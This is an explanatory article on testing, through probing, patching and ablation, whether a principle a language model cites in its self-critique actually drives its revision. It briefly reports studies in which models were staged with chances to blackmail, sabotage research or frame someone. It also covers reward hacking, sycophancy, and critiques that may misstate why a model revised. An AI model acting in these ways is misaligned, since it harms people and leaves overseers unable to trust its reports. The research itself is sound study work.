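# Testing from a language model's activations whether a cited principle drives its self-revision

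## Self-critique, revision and reading a model's activations

In self-revision, a language model criticises its own draft and then writes a new version without outside feedback. Developers often give the model a written rule, such as a ban on disclosing private information, and in its critique the model names a rule or value as the reason for the change. This reason is the cited principle. The text alone cannot establish that the cited principle caused the revision, even when the critique cites privacy and the revision protects it. Researchers have therefore begun to look for evidence in the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes to produce each word.

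### Draft, critique, revision

The procedure became widely known through Constitutional AI, a training method from the AI company Anthropic. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, started with a model trained only to be helpful and gave it prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. In their worked example, a user asks for help getting into a neighbour's wifi, and the model's draft recommends an app. The researchers then give the model a fixed instruction to identify ways in which its answer is harmful, unethical, racist, sexist, toxic, dangerous or illegal. The model writes in its critique that breaking into someone's wifi invades their privacy and may be illegal. A second fixed instruction is to rewrite the answer without the harmful content, and the new answer advises against breaking in.

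A principle here is a pair of instructions, one for the critique and one for the revision. Bai and colleagues wrote 16 principles, many of them similar and about harm in general. They ran four rounds per prompt and drew a principle at random for each round. They then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the original prompts and the revised answers, without the critiques, and mixed in ordinary helpful answers to keep the model useful. A later stage uses reinforcement learning on the model's own comparisons between answers and involves no revision.

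This design leaves unclear how much the critique contributes to the revision. The revision instruction repeats the list of harms from the critique instruction, so the model could produce the same revision without using its critique. The model's wifi critique also cites privacy, which the supplied principle does not mention. Bai and colleagues kept the critique step because it might make the model's reasoning more transparent, although in their tests large models revised about as well without it.

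Practice has since varied, though some developers still work with one principle at a time. The pipeline in *Beyond Preferences* (2026) asks for a critique under a single principle, consisting of a rationale and a list of required changes, and then instructs the reviser to use only that critique. The revision prompt does not contain the principle itself. This is cleaner than the original arrangement, although the same prompt also asks the reviser to refuse unsafe requests. *Statutory AI* (2026) replaces principles written for the purpose with articles of the penal code, and matches them by hand to categories of request.

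Other developers supply a whole constitution at once. *Reflect* (Bell, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) puts every principle in the prompt before the model writes its draft. The model then scores the draft from 1 to 5 on each principle, and critiques and revises it only if some score falls below 3. Much the same group later trained models to follow this routine in *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (Bell, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). They fine-tuned five models on worked examples in which a larger model, GPT-4.1, had written everything but the drafts, and then used reinforcement learning. These models draft, critique and revise in a single pass, under principles that were not used in training. Bell and colleagues describe the output as an auditable trace of why the model revised, but their reward depends on format, length and how a judge model compares the answers, and does not check that the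 critique produced the revision.

Anthropic has moved away from lists of standalone principles. Its January 2026 constitution for its Claude models is a long document that gives reasons for its guidance, and Claude uses it to write and rank training answers. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, describe one such pipeline. In the last step, Claude rereads a conversation alongside the relevant section of the constitution and rewrites the answer to fit. They then tested the trained models in staged situations that offered a chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Leaving out the rewriting step raised the rate of misconduct to 19%, which they describe as a nineteen-fold difference. Rewriting under a principle can evidently change what a model learns, but this result doesn't show whether the principle drives the rewrite.

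### Where the principle comes from

In all the procedures above, a person supplies the principle in the prompt. This makes testing easier, because a researcher can replace or delete the principle and see whether the revision changes.

In *Latent Principle Discovery for Language Model Self-Improvement* (Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo, 2025), the model chooses the principle itself. It sees its own draft and a reference answer as a hint, then proposes a principle for improving the draft. It then critiques the draft and revises it, without seeing the reference during the revision step. If the revision is closer to the reference than the draft was, the draft, principle and revision can enter the training set, without the critique. The trained model names principles and revises without a hint. Filtering by closeness to the reference selects for principles that precede good revisions, whether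 or not the revisions came from them.

Moral self-correction works without a stated principle. The term goes back to Ganguli, Askell and colleagues (2023), in *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*. They added to test questions a sentence that asked for an answer free of bias and stereotypes. They did not define bias, relying instead on the concept the model had already learned. Later studies ask models to revise drafts in a similar way. In *Explaining Intrinsic Moral Self-Correction with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Lee, Chang and colleagues (2025) have a model complete a sentence and then ask it to make the completion "clear, respectful, and non-toxic". The model does not write a critique or cite any principle.

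Most activation studies of self-revision examine moral self-correction. Liu, Mao and colleagues (2024) studied a model's internal states during this process in *Intrinsic Self-correction for Enhanced Morality*, and *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (2025) again worked with toxic speech and social bias. Researchers probably favor toxicity because automatic classifiers can score it in bulk. Such a study can show how an instruction to be non-toxic changes a model's activations, but it has no cited principle to test, so applying its result to a critique that invokes privacy requires extrapolation.

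### The address example

For example, a user wants to get back in touch with a former colleague, and the model's draft reply includes the colleague's home address. When prompted to critique the draft under a principle that protects people's private information, the model cites privacy and points to the address. Its revision leaves the address out and suggests writing to the colleague's workplace.

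At least five explanations predict exactly this text. The most obvious is that the model removed the address because it applied the privacy principle.

The model may have a general habit of caution, which safety training tends to instil. It would then remove anything sensitive from a draft, whether a home address or the dose of a medicine, and cite "privacy" as the nearest label. Prompts can directly encourage this habit, as the line about unsafe requests in *Beyond Preferences* may do.

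The instruction to revise may also be enough to cause the change, whatever principle it cites. A model told to change something may well change the most conspicuous thing, which in a short friendly reply is the street address. Lee and colleagues control for this with an instruction that asks for a more concise version and mentions no value. Training can strengthen the tendency to make changes. For Reflect-Reasoning, Bell and colleagues removed some of the examples that kept the draft unchanged, so that two thirds of the training examples contained a revision.

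The removal may also have been determined before the critique began. The request and the draft are in the model's context when it starts the critique, and its activations at that point might already make it likely to drop the address. The critique would then justify the removal without having caused it.

A fluent critique is not evidence that its content affects the revision, because a model can write one by imitation. A model that has read many critiques has learned that complaints about home addresses mention privacy, and it can write a similar sentence. Bai and colleagues put sample critiques and revisions in the prompt because the model sometimes wrote a critique when it should have written a revision, or the reverse. Reflect-Reasoning models learn the form of a critique from ones written by GPT-4.1.

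More than one of these accounts can be true at once, and the mixture could differ from draft to draft. Reading the transcript more closely will not distinguish between them.

### Revisions as training data

For a single reply, the user may care only that the address is gone. The model's reason for removing it matters more once revisions become training data, because developers then read the logged critiques as a record of what the model learned.

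Suppose a developer collects ten thousand revisions whose critiques all cite privacy, then trains a model on only the prompts and revised answers. If general caution drove the revisions, the reviser will also have cut shop addresses and office telephone numbers, and left in intrusions that don't look dangerous, such as a passing mention of a neighbour's divorce. The trained model will learn that pattern, even though every critique cites privacy. *Living constitutions* (2026) praises a written constitution as something people can read, cite and argue with, unlike values left implicit in preference data. Arguing over the wording of the privacy principle is much less useful if the wording had little effect on the revisions.

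Training a model on its own revisions can also have effects that its critiques would not lead anyone to expect. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute tested seven methods that train a model to agree with itself, using models they had deliberately given particular faults. One method was self-refinement: the model drafts an answer, is asked to review and improve it, and then trains on the improved version. Self-refinement reduced reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) in about 80% of runs, but like the other six methods, it more often than not increased sycophancy (here, confirming a user's wrong answer). Much of the reduction in faults such as reward hacking came simply from fine-tuning on the model's own outputs, even with no selection among them. The refinement prompt names no principle, so the study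 does not directly test whether cited principles drive revision.

Written reasons might shape the next model, however, if they stay in the training data. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on answers that merely avoided misconduct, and its misconduct rate fell from 22% to 15%. When the answers also included open reasoning about ethics, the rate fell to about 3%. A written reason might have this effect even if it played no part in producing the answer beside it, so a developer who sees good behaviour afterwards cannot infer that the original critique was an accurate account.

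### What there is to measure inside a model

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it maintains a running vector, or list of numbers, called the residual stream, which holds a few thousand numbers in a mid-sized model. The token passes through a stack of layers, typically a few dozen, and each layer computes a result from the stream and adds it back in. An activation is the vector the model computes at one layer for one token. Because every layer writes to the stream by addition, Lee and colleagues treat it as the natural place both to read a representation and to intervene on one.

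After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector x by a matrix A and adds a constant b. The result, Ax + b, contains one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. To get probabilities, the model exponentiates each logit and divides by the total. For any two candidate tokens the total cancels, which leaves a simple relation:

log(p₁ / p₂) = logit₁ − logit₂

This difference is the log odds, the usual measure of an intervention's effect. Suppose the revision so far ends with "You can reach her" and the candidates for the next token are "at", which leads to the address, and "through", which leads to her employer. If an intervention lowers the log odds of "at" against "through" by 1 nat (the unit for natural logarithms), the odds fall by a factor of about 2.7.

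Much of this research also assumes that a model represents a concept as a direction, a unit vector v in the space of activations. The dot product x·v measures how far an activation x extends along v, which is further when the concept is more strongly present. To find a direction, researchers often average the activations over texts that have the property, subtract the average over texts that lack it, and rescale the result to length one. Lee and colleagues built their toxicity direction from 4,000 toxic and 4,000 non-toxic prompts. This method picks up every systematic difference between the two sets of texts, so a "privacy" direction built from carelessly chosen examples could partly represent street numbers or a hint of danger. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in the review *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe this general approach as proposing a concept first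 and then looking for parts of the network that seem to match it. The network may not use the same concepts as the researcher.

Four techniques recur in this work.

In probing, researchers train a simple classifier, called a probe, to read a property from a model's activations, such as whether the draft violates someone's privacy. If the probe succeeds on new texts, the activations contain that information. As Sharkey and colleagues stress, this is a correlation, and the model may not use the information.

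Steering adds a multiple of a direction v to the model's activations x during generation, giving x + αv, where α sets the strength. If steering along the privacy direction makes the model drop the address with no principle in the prompt, then that direction can cause the revision. The model may still have used a different mechanism when it made the revision without steering.

Activation patching uses two runs of the same model. The researcher copies an activation from one run, the donor, into the corresponding place in the other, the recipient, and lets the recipient continue. If the donor's prompt contains a privacy principle and the recipient's contains a brevity principle, the result would show whether copying that activation is enough to make the model remove the address.

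Ablation means removing a direction or a component and checking what the output loses. For a direction v, the researcher subtracts the part of the activation x that lies along it, which leaves x − (x·v)v. If the revised text then still contains the address, deleting the address depended on that direction or on something else that the ablation damaged.

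## What it means for a cited principle to drive a revision

The sentence "the privacy principle drove the revision" covers at least five claims, listed here from weakest to strongest:

- The critique cites privacy (citation).
- The model's activations encode that the draft violates someone's privacy (encoding).
- Changing that encoding can change the revision (sufficiency).
- The ordinary revision depends on the encoding, so without it the address would have stayed (necessity).
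- The effect belongs to privacy, and not to a related principle or to general caution (specificity).

### How each claim can hold while the next fails

A model might end every critique with "to protect privacy", whether the draft contains a home address or a spelling mistake. Its activations must carry enough information to produce that phrase, but they need not distinguish drafts that expose someone from drafts that don't, so the model can cite privacy without encoding whether a draft violates it.

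An activation can encode information without being sufficient to change a model's answer. In *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) asked models questions with an unstated condition, such as whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash (the car has to be there). Their probes distinguished these questions from edited versions without the condition, with 94.5% accuracy in Qwen3-14B and 88% in GPT-OSS-20B. They then copied in an activation from a prompt that stated the condition. This shifted the log odds towards the right answer by 6.4 nats in Qwen3-14B and by −0.07 in GPT-OSS-20B. These figures come from one layer and the last token of the prompt, so GPT-OSS-20B may still use the information somewhere else. Similarly, a model revising the address draft could encode that the colleague is exposed but choose what to cut by length.

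An encoding can be sufficient for a revision without being necessary if the revision instruction itself calls for removing harmful content, as in Constitutional AI. Inserting the privacy encoding into a run with a neutral instruction might make the model drop the address. In the ordinary run, the instruction already makes the model drop it, so deleting the encoding changes nothing.

An encoding can also be necessary for a revision without being sufficient. Suppose the model removes an address only when it encodes both a privacy violation and the fact that the resident is a private person. Deleting either encoding brings the address back, but inserting one alone does not make the model remove it. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) stress in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that neither necessity nor sufficiency implies the other. Necessity ranks higher here only because it concerns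 the revision the model ordinarily makes.

Specificity fails when deleting the "privacy" encoding restores the address in this draft and also the dose of a medicine in another. The researcher may then have deleted something like a general request to apply a principle. In *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*, Xu and Sun (2026) found this kind of overlap between a steering vector for Kantian ethics and one for utilitarianism. Prompts for the two frameworks made the model's answers diverge, but both vectors moved the scores for both frameworks in the same way. The component that distinguished the frameworks made up only 5–8% of a vector's squared length. Xu and Sun added vectors rather than deleting them, but deleting such a vector would also fail to isolate one framework.

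### The causal graph and its two routes

The causal graph has four nodes: the principle text in the prompt, the model's internal representation of the principle as it applies to the draft, the written critique, and the revision. The principle text affects the representation, which affects both the critique and the revision. The critique also affects the revision because the model rereads it. Direct arrows from the principle text to the critique and the revision represent its effects through activations the researcher did not select. The request and the draft affect everything after them. The graph has no loops because activations at a later token never affect those at an earlier one in these models, as *The Hydra Effect* (2023) explains.

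The representation can therefore affect the revision by two routes. On the written route, it shapes the critique, which the model then reads. On the silent route, as the model writes each word of the revision, it draws directly on activations it computed for the principle, the draft and the critique, including information it never put into words. Some procedures rule out the silent route. In *Beyond Preferences*, the revision prompt contains the critique but not the principle, so if the reviser starts afresh from that prompt, the principle can affect the revision only through the text of the critique.

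A model uses a principle if the principle's content contributes to the revision, whether through the written critique or silently. Saying that the critique itself contributed requires evidence for the written route, because a critique can be accurate without being a cause. If the same representation produces both the critique and the revision, the critique gives the true reason, but the model would have made the same revision without it. That would fit Bai and colleagues' finding that large models revised about as well with no critique, although so would revisions that the principle did not influence. A developer who hopes to correct revisions by editing critiques needs the critiques to affect the revisions, while one who only wants to know what a model would learn from the revisions can accept either route.

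Because of the written route, a researcher can also miss the principle's influence by looking for it too late. Suppose the critique reads "privacy: delete the street address". The model could follow the last four words without referring to privacy again. The principle would still have driven the revision by leading the model to write that instruction, but a researcher who ablated the privacy representation only during the revision would find no effect.

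Testing each link in a causal chain separately does not show whether the first step causes the last. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) illustrates this with an example from the philosopher Ned Hall. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The hiker's survival depends on ducking, and the ducking depends on the boulder, but the boulder did not cause the hiker to survive. Similarly, a privacy principle may lead the model to write a critique that cites privacy and includes an instruction to delete the address, and that instruction may cause the deletion. If a brevity principle would have led to the same instruction on grounds of length, the deletion does not depend on which of the two principles the prompt contained.

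The "internal representation" in the graph is a hypothesis about particular activations. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) provides a formal framework for testing it. The researcher writes down a simple algorithm, here "decide whether the draft exposes a private person, and if so remove the details", and pairs its intermediate variable with a set of activations. Swapping those activations between runs should change the output in the same way as changing the variable would. If the researcher copies them from a run on a draft with a shop's address into the run on the draft with the colleague's home address, the model should keep the home address. Copying them in the other direction should make it delete the shop's address. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) adds that in large models researchers can expect only an approximate match, which they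 can score as the share of swaps that turn out as predicted. Ablation is less informative because, as Geiger and colleagues note, it can show whether a model uses a concept but not how.

### Total effect, insertion and removal

These tests rest on an interventionist view of causation. In the philosopher James Woodward's version, X causes Y if some intervention on X would change Y, where an intervention must affect Y only through X. Older versions relied on free human action, which cannot play that central role according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*. Woodward's definition doesn't depend on that notion, so it applies to changes in a vector as well as to human actions.

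Let z(p, m) be the log odds of "remove the address" over "keep it" when the prompt contains principle p and the representation has the value it would take under principle m. A researcher can read z from the model's scores at the word where the two revisions part, or estimate it by sampling many revisions and counting. Write 1 for the privacy principle and 0 for an irrelevant one, such as a rule to use British spelling. Then:

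total effect = z(1,1) − z(0,0)

effect of inserting the representation = z(0,1) − z(0,0)

effect of removing the representation = z(1,1) − z(1,0)

The following numbers are invented, and the last column assumes that the model either removes the address or keeps it.

| Principle in the prompt | Representation taken from | Log odds of removal | Chance of removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | Privacy run | +3.0 | 95% |
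| Irrelevant | Irrelevant run | −1.0 | 27% |
| Irrelevant | Privacy run | +1.4 | 80% |
| Privacy | Irrelevant run | +1.8 | 86% |

The total effect is 4 nats. Inserting the representation recovers 2.4 of them, or 60%, while removing it reduces the effect by 1.2, or 30%. A researcher who ran only the insertion would conclude that the representation accounts for most of the effect, but one who ran only the removal would call it minor, because the model still deletes the address 86% of the time.

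Both quantities are called the "indirect effect", which causes confusion. The epidemiologists James Robins and Sander Greenland call the removal version the total indirect effect and the insertion version the pure indirect effect. Ban, Jiang and colleagues (2022) use the same terms in *Testing Pre-trained Language Models' Understanding of Distributivity via Causal Mediation Analysis*. Each indirect effect has a matching direct effect, the part that bypasses the representation, and the two sum to the total effect. For removal, the direct effect is z(1,0) − z(0,0), and 1.2 + 2.8 = 4. For insertion, it is z(1,1) − z(0,1), as in *Beyond Surface Structure* (2024), and 2.4 + 1.6 = 4.

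Other pairings do not generally add up to the total. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020), which introduced this kind of analysis to language models, combines the insertion effect with the direct effect that belongs to removal. Here those sum to 5.2. Ban and colleagues point out that this pairing is guaranteed to add up to the total only in linear models. Geiger and colleagues use the removal effect and the direct effect that belongs to insertion, which here sum to 2.8. All of these definitions are legitimate, but "60% of the effect passes through the representation" means little unless we know which run received the patch.

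A high percentage may also reflect how much the researcher copied. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) prove that replacing the activations at every position of one layer reproduces the total effect exactly, if the two inputs have the same length and line up. We would therefore learn nothing about privacy from recovering all 4 nats this way, because everything after that layer depends on it. Patching only some positions can even overshoot the total effect. When Tanyel and Ayvaz patched two words of a film review in the model Pythia-410m, the output moved by about 120% of it.

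### Why insertion and removal disagree

The gap between the two effects is an interaction: how much the effect of the representation depends on which principle is in the prompt. In the invented example it is

z(1,1) − z(1,0) − z(0,1) + z(0,0) = 3 − 1.8 − 1.4 − 1 = −1.2

A negative value means that the routes overlap. The representation alone adds 2.4 nats and the principle's other effects add 2.8, but together they add only 4. A positive value would mean that each route adds more when the other is present, as when a privacy violation counts only if the resident is also a private person. Removing the representation would then have a larger effect than inserting it.

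Backup routes are one source of overlap. If a researcher deletes the privacy representation while the model is revising, the model can rebuild it from the word "privacy" in the critique. In the run with the irrelevant principle, the critique doesn't contain that word, so inserting the representation shows its full effect.

Researchers have measured such compensation in GPT-2 small, an early language model. Given a sentence in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives a drink to someone, the model completes it with "Mary". Three attention heads (components that move information between tokens) contribute much of the model's preference for "Mary". *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing all three lowers this preference only from 2.57 to 2.29, because eight backup heads compensate. Removing the backups as well does 1.9 times as much damage as the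 separate effects added together. Backups rarely make up the whole loss. Heimersheim and Nanda cite an estimate that they replace about 70% of it, so the original component's effect is still detectable, but the component looks far less important than it is.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, dispute the idea that a backup switches on. They studied how four models judge statements true or false. One or two internal directions carry 53–57% of the total effect in this task. They weakened these directions in steps, rather than deleting them outright, and measured how other components responded. A backup that switches on should not change until the weakening passes some threshold, but 68 of the 81 components they tested changed linearly. Most were already opposing the main signal and opposed it less as it weakened. Ahmad and colleagues call these components counterweights,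 and also found them among GPT-2 small's heads.

In the address example, a counterweight that responded in the same proportion in every run would also push back when the researcher inserted the representation, so it would shrink the effects of insertion and removal equally. It could explain why a representation that writes strongly towards deletion has a modest overall effect, but not why inserting it has an effect of 2.4 and removing it an effect of 1.2. Explaining that gap requires either a route that depends on the prompt or an output that levels off once several routes push in the same direction.

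### Two principles that would each have sufficed

Some procedures, such as *Reflect*, put a whole constitution in the prompt. Suppose it contains the privacy principle and another against helping people track someone down. Suppose also, again with invented numbers, that the log odds of removing the address are −1 with neither principle, +3 with either alone and +3.3 with both. Deleting either principle lowers the log odds by only 0.3 nats, while deleting both lowers them by 4.3.

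Philosophers call this overdetermination. In the standard example, which Mueller retells, Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle and both rocks hit it at once. The bottle would have broken without Suzy's rock, and also without Billy's, so a simple test of necessity implies that neither rock broke it. In the address example, the same test would imply that neither principle contributed to the revision.

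The usual fix is to change one cause while the other is disabled. With the tracking principle already deleted, deleting the privacy principle causes a loss of 4 nats. Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's theory of causation permits such combined interventions, although *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (2017) finds an anomaly in how it separates overdetermination from preemption. In preemption, Suzy's rock arrives first, and Billy's would have broken the bottle only if hers had missed. For the revision, this would mean that the tracking principle plays no part until someone deletes the privacy principle. Deleting the privacy principle alone produces the same small loss under overdetermination and preemption, so it can't distinguish them. Gong and colleagues prove that examining components one at a time in the intact model cannot always distinguish a dormant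 backup from an irrelevant component.

If both principles were active, privacy was one of two sufficient causes, and a critique that cites only privacy is true but incomplete. It could also mislead a developer about the effect of deleting the privacy principle, which would hardly change the revision. How often this happens inside models is unclear. In 2024 Mueller knew of no demonstrated case of simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, and thought that causes usually add up, so each one can be detected. Mueller still recommends testing both deletion and insertion. Inserting either principle into a prompt with neither raises the log odds by 4 nats, so insertion reveals a cause that single deletions nearly miss.

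### A principle that works only through general caution

Suppose instead that the privacy principle works only by making the model more cautious. Its total effect relative to the spelling rule is still 4 nats, and the privacy representation may pass both the insertion and the removal test. But a principle against dangerous medical advice, also by making the model more cautious, gives log odds of, say, +2.7. The total effect of the privacy principle relative to the medical one is then 0.3 nats.

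All these effects are relative to the comparison prompt because, as Heimersheim and Nanda emphasise, patching detects only what differs between two prompts. If one prompt is about the Colosseum and the other about the Louvre, patching can find where the model handles the landmark, but not the parts of the model that treat both prompts as questions about a place. Comparing a privacy principle with a spelling principle changes both the topic and whether the principle calls for caution, so the comparison cannot separate their effects.

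Li and colleagues tested 14 models on questions with a hidden condition and on versions with the condition edited out. Seven of the models often gave the answer that suited the condition even when it was gone, and their accuracy was 11–33 points lower on the edited questions than on the originals. If the researchers had used only the original questions, these models' caution would have looked like reasoning.

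Caution can enter a patching experiment in two ways. The activation the researcher copies may already contain a general caution signal alongside the privacy signal. The intervention is then "fat-handed", a term Xu and Sun take from Baumgartner and Gebharter's *Constitutive relevance, mutual manipulability, and fat-handedness*, because it changes its target together with something else that affects the outcome. It fails Woodward's condition, and the 2.4 nats from insertion cannot count as evidence about privacy. Alternatively, the copied activation may contain only the privacy signal, which then raises caution later in the computation. In that case the intervention is sound, and the principle caused the revision, with caution as an intermediate step.

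Holding caution at its ordinary level would remove the effect in both cases, so this test cannot distinguish them. The researcher has to remove the caution signal from the copied activation and let the rest of the computation run freely. If the address still disappears, privacy is producing the caution. Even then, the effect is not specific to privacy, because any principle that raised caution as much would also have removed the address.

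## Probing: whether the principle is represented during critique and revision

If the privacy principle drove the revision of the address draft, at some point between the draft and the new version the model's activations should encode that the draft violates someone's privacy. Probing tests for that encoding. The first studies of what happens inside a model during moral self-correction relied on probing.

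### From a classifier to a similarity score

A probe is usually a logistic regression on the activation x from one layer:

P(violation) = σ(w·x + b)

Here w is a vector with one weight for each number in the activation, b sets the threshold, and the function σ turns any number into a probability.

Studies of self-correction mostly use only the weights. They drop b and compute the cosine similarity between w and the activations in each revision round:

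cos(x, w) = x·w / (|x| |w|)

Cosine similarity, cos(x, w), ranges from −1 (opposite directions) through 0 (a right angle) to 1 (the same direction). Some papers instead report cosine distance, 1 − cos(x, w), which ranges from 0 to 2, with 1 for a right angle. With a privacy probe, a researcher could track the similarity at each layer as the model processes the draft, writes the critique and produces the revision. Without the threshold b, the researcher can tell that one round lies closer to "violation" than another, but not whether either round counts as a violation.

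### Toxicity and bias across revision rounds

*Intrinsic Self-correction for Enhanced Morality* was the first study to apply this method to moral self-correction. It tested Mistral 7B, a model without safety training, on three benchmarks. Winogender tests gender bias by having the model choose a pronoun for someone in a particular job. BBQ asks questions that the context leaves open, so any answer other than "unknown" rests on a stereotype. RealToxicity tests whether the model can continue a piece of text without toxic language. The model went through five rounds on the first two benchmarks and ten on the third, and every round included an instruction to avoid bias or toxicity.

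Only RealToxicity had a trained probe, a toxicity classifier with 91% accuracy. For the other two benchmarks, the researchers used the activations of ten biased statements as the direction, reasoning that a classifier cannot easily detect implicit bias. This method is cruder because the resulting vector also encodes the statements' grammar and subject matter.

In the early layers, the runs with and without a self-correction instruction look alike. They separate from about layer 15 on the two question-answering benchmarks and from about layer 23 on RealToxicity. Even after they separate, the gap is small. On RealToxicity, scores range from about 0.98 to 1.03 on a scale from 0 to 2, where lower means less toxic.

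The researchers also measured attention heads separately from feed-forward layers, which many in the field regard as a store of knowledge. The attention heads' output became less toxic or biased over the rounds on all three benchmarks. The feed-forward layers' output stayed slightly less toxic than the baseline on RealToxicity, but it became more biased on the question-answering benchmarks, and by the second round it was worse than with no instruction.

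These results led them to propose that moral self-correction is superficial. On this hypothesis, the instruction gives the model a shortcut to a more acceptable answer by changing how it associates tokens, while the immoral content in its activations stays much the same. They also found that for 87% of 300 RealToxicity prompts, the model's text followed a similar pattern over the rounds, and the model tended to add inoffensive sentences while repeating the toxic phrase. For example, when it continued a news item about a goalkeeper who had called her opponents "a bunch of cowards", its second version kept the insult and added that she had since apologised.

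### Whether a small gap makes self-correction superficial

The added sentences are good evidence for the hypothesis in that setting. The privacy equivalent would be a revision that keeps the colleague's home address and adds a reminder to respect her privacy. In the running example, the revision removes the address, so this evidence does not apply there.

The small gap in the scores is much weaker evidence. Distances of 0.98 and 1.03 correspond to cosines of 0.02 and −0.03, or angles of about 89 and 92 degrees. Mistral 7B's activations have 4,096 dimensions, and two random directions in a space that large are almost always nearly at right angles, with a cosine that typically differs from zero by about 0.016. The gap of 0.05 is about three times that.

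A shift of this size could also change the probe's classification. In an invented example, the activation has length 100, w has length 1 and the threshold is zero. Moving the cosine from −0.03 to 0.02 moves w·x from −3 to +2, which flips the classification from toxic to non-toxic. Covering the full range of cosine distance, from 2 to 0, would require the activation to reverse completely, which would erase everything else it encodes, such as the topic and the grammar. The shift is better compared with the distance between ordinary toxic and non-toxic texts along the same direction.

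Reblitz-Richardson (2026) made such a comparison in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, training probes for six moral categories, such as care and fairness, on sentences matched with neutral ones of similar length, structure and topic. In a small model, OLMo-2 1B, the average cosine between the six directions was 0.26. That number is hard to interpret alone, but non-moral concepts put through the same procedure gave 0.013. The moral directions therefore share something that the control directions do not, although it could be emotional charge rather than morality.

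Some results in *Intrinsic Self-correction for Enhanced Morality* itself are evidence against interpreting the small gap as a sign that self-correction is superficial. When the researchers put the correct answer into the instruction, accuracy rose from 0.633 to 1.00, but the bias score remained well above the bottom of its scale. They interpreted this as bias that the model had not removed, but the result gives at least as much reason to doubt that the bottom of the scale is a meaningful target. In another test, they compared pairs of instructions and used the differences in score across 28 layers to predict whether the second would fix an answer that the first had got wrong. The predictions were 88–98% accurate, so small differences are evidently informative about behaviour. On the question-answering benchmarks, the model stayed more accurate than the baseline while its feed-forward layers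 scored as more biased, so it is hard to treat that score as a measure of how well the correction worked.

The hypothesis also assumes that a genuine correction would make toxicity fade from the activations. This is doubtful because the toxic draft remains in the context in later rounds, and a model that deletes an insult because it is an insult has to represent it as one. Likewise, a model that applies the privacy principle should encode a violation strongly while writing the critique and weakly in the revised text. A score averaged over the whole input combines these two stages.

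### Convergence, and whether self-correction is innate

In *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, much the same group then examined why self-correction works at all if it is superficial. They tracked the toxicity score over many rounds in Zephyr-7B, a fine-tuned version of Mistral 7B. Both the score and the toxicity of the text levelled off, the latter after about six rounds on average. Immoral instructions in every round raised the score above its level with no instruction. When only rounds 2, 5 and 8 had immoral instructions, the score jumped each time, even after several moral rounds.

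The researchers infer that an instruction activates a moral or immoral concept in the model. The jumps show that the score closely follows the latest instruction, but that could be because the instruction changes how the model treats its draft, or just because the probe responds to the instruction's wording.

They also argue that the moral concept reduces the model's uncertainty, which they measure by how much the meaning of its answers varies when it answers repeatedly. To test this, they used the change in score at each layer between two random rounds to predict whether uncertainty had fallen or stayed the same. The predictions were right 83% of the time. But both quantities tend to drift in one direction over the rounds, so a classifier that could only tell which round came later would also do well. They leave the causal relationships to future work.

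An earlier version, *On the Intrinsic Self-Correction Capability of LLMs* (Liu, Mao and colleagues, 2024), also offered a mathematical derivation. It multiplies the probabilities that the question, each instruction and each answer express the moral concept. Every factor is below one, so the effect of each further round shrinks. The derivation assumes that questions, instructions and answers are independent of one another, which is implausible because the model writes each answer in response to the question and instructions.

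Liu, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Moral Self-correction is Not An Innate Capability in Language Models*, argue that if self-correction were innate, models would be sensitive to the moral difference between their own answers. They showed Mistral 7B two of its answers from the same series of revisions and asked which was less toxic. It chose correctly less often than it had reduced toxicity when revising. On four of six types of bias in BBQ, adding the self-correction dialogue made the model worse at identifying the stereotyped group. A model can therefore write a better answer without reliably recognising it as better. In the case of the address draft, the model's later answers about its revision may likewise not reflect what it encoded at the time.

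Liu and colleagues' evidence from activations is harder to interpret. They measured the cosine similarity between the model's activations and those of a "warrant", a sentence that states or supports the right answer, such as "the answer to the question is unknown". For RealToxicity, the warrants were non-toxic continuations. Removing a stronger model's feedback from the input left this score unchanged, and they conclude that the model cannot use the feedback effectively. Yet in their results, average toxicity was 0.022 with feedback, compared with 0.043 for self-correction alone and 0.053 for no correction. Either the score did not capture what the feedback changed, or earlier answers still in the context already reflected the feedback.

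Some of this research has since moved away from activations. *Discourse Heuristics For Paradoxically Moral Self-Correction* (2025) studies the text corpus instead, on the grounds that analysing hidden states is not a straightforward way to explain such behaviour.

### When the probe picks up the word "privacy"

The instructions in these studies name the value they are meant to promote, so a probe may detect only the word for that value. This problem is worse in a critique under a privacy principle, because the word "privacy" may appear in the principle, the critique instruction and the critique. Attention heads carry information about those words forward to later tokens. A probe could then distinguish runs with a privacy principle from runs with a brevity principle, with an AUROC close to 1.0, just by detecting the word "privacy".

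A "privacy" probe might respond to the word itself, to the topic of personal details, or to the fact that this draft exposes someone. Only the last is evidence that the model has applied the principle to the draft.

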